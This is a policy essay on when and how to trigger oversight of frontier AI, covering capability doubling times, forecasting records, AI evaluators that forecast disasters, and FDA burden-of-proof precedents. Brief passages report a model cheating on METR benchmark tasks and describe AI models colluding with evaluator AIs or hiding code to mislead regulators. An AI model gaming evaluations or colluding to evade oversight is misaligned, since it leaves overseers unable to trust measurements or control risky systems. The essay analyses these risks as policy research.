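Researchers have estimated d for hacking and software work by measuring "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate for cyber tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also calculated 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives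 a separate cyber estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research. The table assumes that oversight takes 12 months to start and that models become dangerous when they can complete eight-hour tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Task length at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 35% | 2 h 50 min |
| Lyptus Research, trend since 2024 | 5.7 months | 23% | 1 h 52 min |
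| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 17% | 1 h 22 min |
| AISI, from METR's software results | 4.2 months | 14% | 1 h 6 min |

An overseer that relied on the November estimate would have set the trigger at 2 hours 50 minutes. If the ability actually doubled every 4.7 months, models would reach eight hours about seven months after that, and oversight would start five months late. Even the faster estimate may be too slow, because the April 2026 models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

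The overseer also has to measure where models are now, and this is getting harder. METR (2026) describes its time horizons as often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, because it has only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. A factor of two is one doubling, so with d at four months the trigger could fire four months early or late. The uncertainty was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out and more than 270 if it counted them as success, and considered none of these figures robust. At four months per doubling, the lowest and highest figures are about 18 months of progress apart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities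 that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Testers can measure a one-hour ability much better than an eight-hour one, which is a practical argument for low triggers. But a low trigger on a benchmark may fire long before models can do comparable work outside it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. This gap is a serious objection to a trigger for automated AI research. It matters less for hacking, where an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once.

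A government can shorten t instead of lowering the trigger. If hiring inspectors and drafting orders in advance cuts the time oversight takes to start from 12 months to four, the trigger rises from one eighth of the dangerous level to one half. Fewer harmless models will set it off, and an error in d will matter less.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of collective forecasts on about a million questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. Forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in one direction.

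In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but two of them still badly underestimated progress.

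The Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest series of surveys. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's round from April and May 2026. One question asked for the longest time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and each group's median answer was between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

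| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold for AI by 2025 | Superforecasters; experts (2022) | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd (2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
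| Longest time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Experts; superforecasters; public (spring 2026) | 3.4; 3.5; 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had predicted the events of 2025, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They expected models to score 88 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, and models reached 81. But they predicted that the leading companies would have $16 billion in revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog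 Planned Obsolescence that her own predictions were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. So an overseer cannot correct every forecast just by moving it earlier.

Good forecasters also change their minds quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term to mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put the likely date in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. An order based on their August forecasts would have needed rewriting within three months.

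Even experts' forecasts depend a lot on which expert is asked. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Few of these questions concern the capabilities that would trigger oversight, and the few resolved forecasts that do have missed in both directions.

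The clearest underestimate of AI capability is in virology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The error mattered for policy because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached that level.

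The respondents scored by Epoch AI made a similar error. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They gave better than even odds that the ratings for hacking (60 percent) and model autonomy (65 percent) would rise from low to medium, and both did. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, they expected models to score 62 percent, and models scored 82 percent. Some had thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. Forecasting a company's risk rating means predicting what the company will declare as well as what its model can do.

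Forecasters erred in the other direction when researchers tested what people could do with a model's help. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict how many would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16 percent for the group with AI, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 percent.

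These two results are hard to combine into a single value for p. By mid-2025 AI had passed the written test that experts linked to a fivefold rise in risk, but models of that period gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. The trial does not rule out help for trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since. But an overseer that had learned to adjust every AI forecast upwards would have been even more wrong about the novices. The record supports adjusting forecasts of benchmark scores upwards, because they have tended to be too low, but it gives much weaker grounds for adjusting forecasts of harm in the same way.

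### Regulation triggered by forecasts

Abaluck proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would build a set of forecasting systems on top of several frontier models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every developer above a compute or capability threshold. Each would independently estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough estimate would lead to regulation, most naturally a pause in development. People would then audit the developer, which could resume once the estimated risk of doing so had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

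Each forecast would define its condition and outcome as precisely as a betting-market contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident by June 2029 that kills at least a million people worldwide and to which access to the model contributed substantially. Because such incidents are rare, the agency would first test the evaluators on more common outcomes, such as release dates, unreleased models' test scores and smaller security incidents. Superforecasters would supplement the evaluators until the evaluators had shown that they could forecast as well.

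The design gives the overseer standing access to evidence, so the overseer can examine it without waiting for a classification. The design does not set the trigger level. Abaluck treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year as clearly unacceptable and leaves lower thresholds to separate analysis.

AI systems may now be good enough at ordinary forecasting for this to be worth trying. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. A later contest met that objection by using live human opponents. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in that contest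 ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. The margin had been 20 points a year earlier.

The evaluators' job is harder than these contests. Many ForecastBench questions come with a current market price, and Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested there had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. Betting markets have no price for what a secret training run will produce. The evaluators would also have to make conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems were significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail top superforecasters. People and AI systems are both weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, the best of both gave AI a 5 percent chance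 of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Inside information might help a great deal, but nobody has yet tested how much.

### The incentive to shade a forecast

A forecaster who cares about the resulting order has a reason to misreport. The usual remedy is a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If the forecaster really believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

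p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. But a small lie raises that penalty only slightly. Suppose a forecaster who believes 10 percent reports 1.9 percent, just under Heron's cut-off. The expected penalty rises by 0.081², or about 0.0066. If avoiding the delay is worth $50 million to the forecaster, the fine would have to be about $7.6 billion per point of penalty to make the lie unprofitable. For a forecaster who believes 3 percent, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion per point. The deterrent is weakest when the forecaster's belief is close to the cut-off, which is also when shading the forecast is easiest.

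Scoring rules can keep a disinterested forecaster careful, but they cannot make a developer's employee neutral about the developer's product. The overseer has to choose forecasters who gain nothing from the order. It should also check for pressure in the other direction, because an official who will take the blame for a disaster but not for a needless delay has a strong incentive to overstate the risk.

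### Disasters that never happen

A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score. If a forecast of 30 percent leads the overseer to block GPT-7's release, the forecast's condition is never met and nobody learns whether 30 percent was reasonable. Only forecasts low enough to let a model through can be tested. The scoring rule therefore never penalizes a forecaster who exaggerates a risk enough to trigger a pause, though it may eventually penalize one who plays a risk down.

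A company is more likely to skip safeguards when its tests suggest the model is harmless. An accurate forecast of the probability of disaster if the company releases the model without safeguards may therefore be low, even though removing the safeguards from a typical model would be dangerous. Alexander describes this gap between conditional and causal forecasts, and notes that researchers are studying it in a computer strategy game, where they can replay history with one thing changed. Abaluck accepts that the causal question is more relevant to decisions, but expects the answers to depend heavily on the details of each regulation.

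Abaluck's more frequent validation events help only in part, because an evaluator who is excellent at predicting release dates could still be hopeless at predicting epidemics. Where possible, it is better to forecast the capability instead of the disaster. For example, evaluators might forecast whether Heron's successor will break into the simulated company network in at least half of 100 attempts by 1 June. The regulator can run that test even while it holds back the release, so the forecast can still be checked. A pause in training would prevent that check, which is one more reason to reserve pauses for the strongest cases. The overseer would then have to estimate separately how much harm the capability would do.

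### Collusion and shared errors

An evaluator built on an AI model could also mislead the overseer deliberately. Abaluck worries that the models under review might collude with the evaluators, for example by offering something in return for a reassuring forecast. The proposed defences are to use evaluators from several sources, hide from developers which ones the agency uses, and respond harshly to any sign of communication. The evaluators would run in a secure environment and send out only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This would also protect the developers' secrets. Companies that hid information would face fines, loss of authorisation or prosecution. Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent a model from hiding code.

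These defences are weaker than they look, because only a few companies make frontier models and a developer could guess which ones the agency was using. The agency could test for collusion by adding doctored records that contain a known danger and checking which evaluators flag it. Evaluators can also fail together without colluding, if they were trained on similar data and all predict too little AI progress.

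Abaluck suggests combining different risks by taking the largest, but does not give a rule for combining evaluators that disagree. Suppose three evaluators put Heron's chance of having the capability at 1, 1 and 10 percent, and the cut-off is still 2 percent. The regulator would let Heron go on sale if it used the median, which is 1 percent, but would delay it if it used the mean, which is 4 percent. Using the median protects the regulator against a single corrupted evaluator, but it also discards the warning if the evaluator at 10 percent is the only one that noticed the danger.

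## Deciding who must prove what: the FDA precedent

When forecasters disagree as widely as Heron's three evaluators did, the outcome can depend on which side has to prove its case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has for decades assigned that burden in several ways. A company must prove its case before it sells a new drug, but it may start a clinical trial unless the agency objects, and it makes the initial decision about whether a change to a medical device needs review. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean only the approval of new products. The rules for trials and device changes may be at least as useful for designing AI oversight.

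### Selling a new drug

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market until the FDA has approved it. The maker's application must contain full reports of the studies into whether the drug is safe and effective. Inconclusive evidence counts against the maker, because the FDA must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or if they "do not show that such drug is safe". It must also refuse if it has too little information to judge safety, or if the maker lacks "substantial evidence", normally from well-controlled clinical trials, that the drug works.

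The FDA has 180 days to approve a drug application or offer the maker a hearing, unless they agree to a longer period. If the FDA misses that deadline, the maker still cannot sell the drug until an approval takes effect.

The maker can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing begins, the FDA can change that agreement without the maker's consent only if the head of the reviewing division identifies, in writing, a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. An AI law could use the same procedure. If Heron's developer and the regulator had agreed beforehand on the tools and the number of attempts, they would have had much less to argue about.

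Once a drug is on the market, the FDA has to make the case for removing it. It must give the maker notice and a hearing, and it generally needs new evidence. It can act if the new and old evidence together no longer show that the drug is safe, even without proof that the drug is dangerous. Sales continue during this process unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard, a decision that the Secretary may not delegate. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, describes a significant drop in the FDA's ability to act after a product reaches the market. An AI overseer would lose even more of that ability after the release of an open-weight model.

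### Starting a clinical trial

A clinical trial has the opposite default and can begin if the FDA does nothing. Its sponsor, usually the drug's maker, files an application with laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one.

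The FDA may put an early trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the sponsor's briefing document for them is misleading. It may also impose a hold if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. A trial can therefore proceed if the agency raises no objection, but the sponsor must supply enough information to assess the risks. For later and larger trials, the FDA can also object that the design clearly cannot meet the trial's objectives.

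The FDA first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. A division director can then order a clinical hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. If the trial is already running, the sponsor may not recruit anyone new, and existing patients should come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA must answer a complete response from the sponsor within 30 days, but the trial stays stopped even if the answer is late.

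When the FDA wrote these rules, one commenter suggested that a hold should wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, unless the safety or rights of the people in the trial were at stake. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the procedure has to be quick because a trial may begin 30 days after the sponsor gives notice, which leaves reviewers little time to decide.

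An AI law could let a developer start a large training run 30 days after filing a safety plan, and let the overseer halt the run with an order that took effect immediately. If a legislature copied only the 30-day clock, developers could start quickly, but the overseer would lack that power to stop them. The legislature would also have to fund enough reviewers, because a run could start after 30 days even if an understaffed overseer hadn't read the plan.

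### Classifying a medical device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Its *Regulatory Controls* page lists general controls for class I, general and special controls for class II, and general controls plus premarket approval for class III. Special controls can include performance standards and patient registries. Premarket approval requires evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

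Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* section, a device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however simple it is. It stays there until the FDA puts it in a lower class or finds it "substantially equivalent" to a suitable device already on sale, known as the predicate. Makers usually seek this finding by filing a 510(k), a premarket notification named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must also show that it is as safe and effective as a device already on sale and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness from the predicate.

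A maker with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its device poses low to moderate risk. The maker asks the FDA to classify the device and may recommend a class. If it recommends class II, it also drafts the special controls. The FDA has 120 days to decide. Once authorized, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones, so the first company does much of the work of writing the rules, and its competitors can then use the shorter 510(k) route.

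A similar route for AI would let a developer show that a new model was no more dangerous than one the overseer had already examined. That is easier than proving safety without a comparison, but small differences between models can add up. If each model could be 5 percent more capable than its predicate, the twentieth successor would be about 2.7 times as capable as the original (1.05^20). The overseer could avoid this by comparing every new model with the same thoroughly tested one.

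The device law also has a sensible rule for cases where nobody knows enough to say whether general or special controls would be enough to make a device safe. The device belongs in class III, the strictest class, if people will use it to support life or prevent serious impairment, or if it presents a potential unreasonable risk of injury. Otherwise it belongs in class I, the least strict. An AI law could likewise base its presumptions on what could go wrong. It could presume that an untested model is above the threshold for biological weapons without presuming the worst about its skill at writing advertisements.

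| Situation | Who has to make the case | What happens until someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a drug trial | The sponsor files data, then the FDA needs grounds to object | The trial may start after 30 days |
| Ending a clinical hold | The sponsor | The trial stays stopped |
| Selling a new drug | The maker | No sale |
| Withdrawing an approved drug | The FDA | Sales continue, except in an emergency |
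| Selling a new type of device | The maker | The device stays in class III |
| Changing a cleared device | The maker judges first, and the FDA may disagree later | The maker acts on its own judgement |

These rules are some evidence that defaults matter more than forecasts. A company may be equally confident about its drug at every stage, but it can use that confidence to start a trial, not to sell the drug. The clinical hold complicates this, because a reviewer who forecasts harm can stop a trial by telephone. The default in favor of trials therefore protects a company much less than it would if it were harder to reverse.

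### Intended use and the maker's claims

The FDA can apply these rules only to drugs and devices, and whether a product counts as either depends largely on its intended use. Both definitions cover products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A maker can therefore influence whether the FDA regulates its product through the claims it makes about it.

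In a 510(k) review, the FDA must judge a device's intended use from the maker's proposed labelling. If people are reasonably likely to use the device in some other, harmful way, the head of the device office can require a statement about that use on the label. The FDA must still clear the device if it is otherwise equivalent to its predicate. In other settings, the agency can look beyond the label to evidence such as advertising and design. But under a rule from 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use its product for an unapproved purpose does not on its own make that purpose an intended use.

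An AI law should be slower to copy this part of the FDA system than any other. Heron's developer could sell the model as a coding assistant, forbid hacking in its terms of service and truthfully say that it never intended the model for attacks. The AI Now Institute notes that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. A capability threshold avoids the problem because it depends on what the model can do, regardless of what its developer claims.

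Small differences can decide whether medical software counts as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In guidance revised in January 2026, the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one recommendation was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions.

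The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products at the same time. Under this guidance, the agency does not regulate low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. In the new version, these can include some wearable sensors that estimate blood pressure. In July 2025 the agency had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, for selling a blood-pressure feature without clearance. The FDA argued that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool and kept selling it, and six months later the FDA moved its guidance towards the company's position. A drug company that disagreed with the FDA about approval could not have sold its product during the dispute.

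### Three court cases about the boundary

The FDA has also lost important cases about which products it may regulate, and about which set of rules applies to them.

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, arguing that nicotine is a drug and that manufacturers intended its effects on the body. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco products as companies customarily sold them. The majority reasoned that the FDA had found tobacco so dangerous that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act would have required it to ban the products, yet Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on sale. The Court did not decide whether a company can intend a medical effect that it never claims. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

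*Genus v. FDA* (2021) concerned a barium sulfate liquid that helps doctors read X-ray images. The FDA argued that it could regulate a product that met the definitions of both a drug and a device as either, and chose the more expensive drug rules. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the FDA must regulate a product as a device if it meets that narrower definition, leaving aside products that combine a drug and a device.

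The third case concerned laboratory-developed tests, which laboratories design and run themselves. The FDA had long maintained that these tests were devices but had mostly chosen not to enforce its device rules against them. In 2024 it adopted a rule to start doing so. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that the tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA did not appeal, and it withdrew the rule that September.

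The courts did not decide any of these cases on how dangerous the product was, and in the tobacco case the evidence of danger even helped the agency lose. An AI regulator could likewise have excellent evidence that a model was dangerous and still lose because the model, or the way its developer used it, fell outside the statute. The AI Now Institute had already used laboratory tests as an example of a question that courts would decide for themselves, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling ended their deference to agencies on ambiguous laws. The institute advises legislators to give a new AI agency express power to interpret terms that the statute leaves open.

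### One software change, step by step

Imagine a company that sells FDA-cleared software for a heart monitor. The software reads signals from a patch on the patient's chest and alerts a clinic to dangerous rhythms. The company's engineers want to replace the noise filter with a simpler one to save battery power.

The company has to decide whether the new filter needs a new 510(k). According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), it does if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The company first considers why it is changing the filter. If it were doing so to improve patients' outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk, it would probably need a new submission. It only wants to save power, so it goes on to a risk assessment, which must also cover unintended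 effects.

The engineers see that a simpler filter might smooth away a short burst of dangerous rhythm. The FDA's page *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* lists changes that may need a submission, including those that modify an existing risk that could result in significant harm. A security patch that affected nothing else would have been easier. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that under the 2016 draft guidance such patches would typically not need a new 510(k).

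The company runs the new filter on 2,000 old recordings, and the filter misses nothing. This result helps, but it does not settle whether the company must submit the change to the FDA. The law firm Sidley (2017) explains that the company must submit it if the change *could* have a significant effect, even when testing indicates that it does not. A change that could make the device significantly safer also needs a submission. The company therefore has to forecast what the filter might do with signals that are not in its recordings.

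If the company that holds the clearance concludes that an update could not plausibly have a significant effect, it writes down its reasons, files them with the test results and releases the update without needing the FDA to approve that decision. On an archived 2008 page, the FDA calls the company "best qualified" to judge whether a change could be significant, and tells it to keep supporting data.

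Two years later an FDA inspector asks for the file, which the company must hand over. The inspector thinks the filter could have hidden a dangerous rhythm and that the company should have submitted the change for clearance. If the inspector is right, the company has been selling a device without clearance since the update, because it may not legally distribute a changed device that needs a new 510(k) until the FDA clears it. The company can contest this and may have a reasonable case. The FDA acknowledges in its 2017 guidance that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret words such as "major" and "significant" differently.

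Manufacturers care a lot about keeping the first decision. The National Law Review reports that 2011 draft guidance on device changes caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw it and start again. The 2017 version largely kept the old approach.

AI developers change their models often, so they would probably need some version of this procedure. Heron's developer might decide for itself whether a new tool or a round of fine-tuning could significantly raise the model's hacking ability. That would be tolerable only if the developer had to record its reasons, the overseer could read them without first proving that Heron was above the threshold, and penalties for a wrong decision ran from the day of the change. Even then, the overseer might find the mistake two years too late. There is another option for changes that developers can foresee. Since 2022, Congress has allowed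 the FDA to authorise a plan for future modifications along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the plan without a new submission each time.

### Where approval fits frontier AI

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Each power strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision, and companies take the tests seriously because they cannot sell without approval. Drug companies also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they will need approval for future products.

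This works for drugs because several conditions hold. The regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and when they test it. Testers know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure them in large groups of patients. It's hard to sell a new drug in secret, partly because insurers won't cover it and doctors won't prescribe it. There are also few enough companies for the regulator to oversee.

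Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Its main developers are well known, and there may never be many of them because training a leading model is so expensive. Large training runs also need data centres, whose owners could notice an undeclared run. However, Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training methods could bring in many smaller developers, and that a company or government abroad could work outside the rules.

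An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, while a customer can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. The overseer would have to decide how much change makes a new product and whether test results for one version apply to another, since evidence can be combined only if the versions are similar enough. A model is also risky before anyone sells it. A failed drug is unlikely to be stolen and used, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for the data centres that hold the models.

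Testing is an even bigger problem. If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients finds no case is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure is good evidence that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 will suffer it. If Heron's successor fails all 100 attempts to break into the simulated network, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get in at least once 95 percent of the time. Testers have no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, and they may not even know what to look for.

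Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Both are biased towards dangers that people have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Controlled trials like Active Site's are also possible, but while a drug stays the same during its trial, AI developers have usually released stronger models by the time a trial ends.

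Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies five years later. They add that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that nothing comparable exists for AI developers. They consider the two greatest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions, and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

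Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The FDA's own powers grew in stages. The 1906 drug law gave the government no veto over new medicines, a 1938 law required review before sale, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Over the same decades, scientists developed better trials and statistics. Lighter AI rules, such as reporting duties, could likewise teach regulators how to test models before regulators get the power to block them. The weakness of this plan, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a disaster severe enough to be hard to recover from could come first. The FDA learned from disasters that a country could survive, such as the poisonous medicine that killed more than a hundred people before Congress passed the 1938 law.

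### The case for an FDA-style regulator

The AI Now Institute makes a good case for borrowing from the FDA, though it does not endorse a new agency. Premarket review requires the company to show that its product is safe, so the public doesn't have to discover the harm and prove who caused it. It also gives large technology firms a strong reason to comply, because the regulator can block them from selling the product, whereas they can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

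Much of the benefit comes from the information companies have to produce. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers might similarly learn more about their models if they needed evidence about them before they could sell them. The FDA also asks whether a drug works, a question AI policy has mostly neglected. Without evidence of a model's benefits, a regulator cannot judge whether they outweigh its risks.

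These arguments are strongest for AI products with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. The institute thinks approval may suit general-purpose models poorly, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It suggests financial regulation as a better guide for them. At a minimum, the institute would require developers to document these models and their training data, so that others could evaluate the products built on them. Many of the experts it consulted thought AI did not need an agency exactly like the FDA.

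### Delay

The idea reached the White House when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon softened the remark. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that caution can kill. It points to beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA first approved three years after they became available in Europe, and cites estimates that such delays kill thousands of people a year. People blame the agency when an approved drug does harm, but seldom notice those who die waiting for a good one. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

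That comparison overstates the regulator's share of the delay. The 10 to 15 years run from discovery to registration and include all the research and trials, whereas the regulator has a statutory period of 180 days to decide on an application. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that the main cost of approval comes from the earlier experiments, not the agency's decision. Delay sometimes saves people, as when the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it.

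Still, 180 days would be 40 to 60 percent of such a model's commercial life, and an AI agency would have the same lopsided incentives as the FDA. A 30-day review limit like the one for clinical trials would address much of the objection if the overseer could stop a release at once for a stated reason. It would suit limited releases best, since a hold could not undo an open-weight release.

### Capture

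A regulator can also become too close to the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that user fees from companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends them. Staff also move between the agency and industry. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. An AI regulator might have a further conflict of interest, since it would probably need to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Out of Control adds that large companies can bear the legal costs and delays of an approval system more easily than start-ups can.

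A regulator can draw on industry's knowledge, which companies usually say it needs, without depending on them for its budget. The fees do pay for enough reviewers to keep applications moving, but a legislature could fund reviews from general taxation instead and give the regulator its own computers. It could protect start-ups by requiring only developers above a size or compute threshold to seek approval. The AI Now Institute recommends designing an agency on the assumption that industry will try to influence it. Regulatory capture would also damage a system that didn't require approval, because a regulator friendly to industry could decline to investigate.

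### No defined product

Out of Control's other main objection is that a pill has a specific use, while an AI model has countless uses, most of them harmless, so demanding proof that the model is safe has no clear meaning. Carpenter and Ezell and the AI Now Institute accept much of this, so the institute would direct FDA-style review mainly at particular applications.

That leaves a gap for the dangers that capability thresholds are supposed to catch. If Heron can break into company networks, it can do so even if nobody has built a product for that purpose. An overseer could fill the gap by requiring Heron's developer to prove that the model fell below the threshold for a few named abilities, with a stated set of tools and an agreed number of attempts. The developer would not have to prove that the model was safe in every use. A later change that could significantly raise one of those abilities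 would require a new test. The developer would know what it had to prove, and the overseer would know which version of the model it had approved. This approach would still not protect against dangers that nobody had thought to name.

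## Letting developers classify their own models

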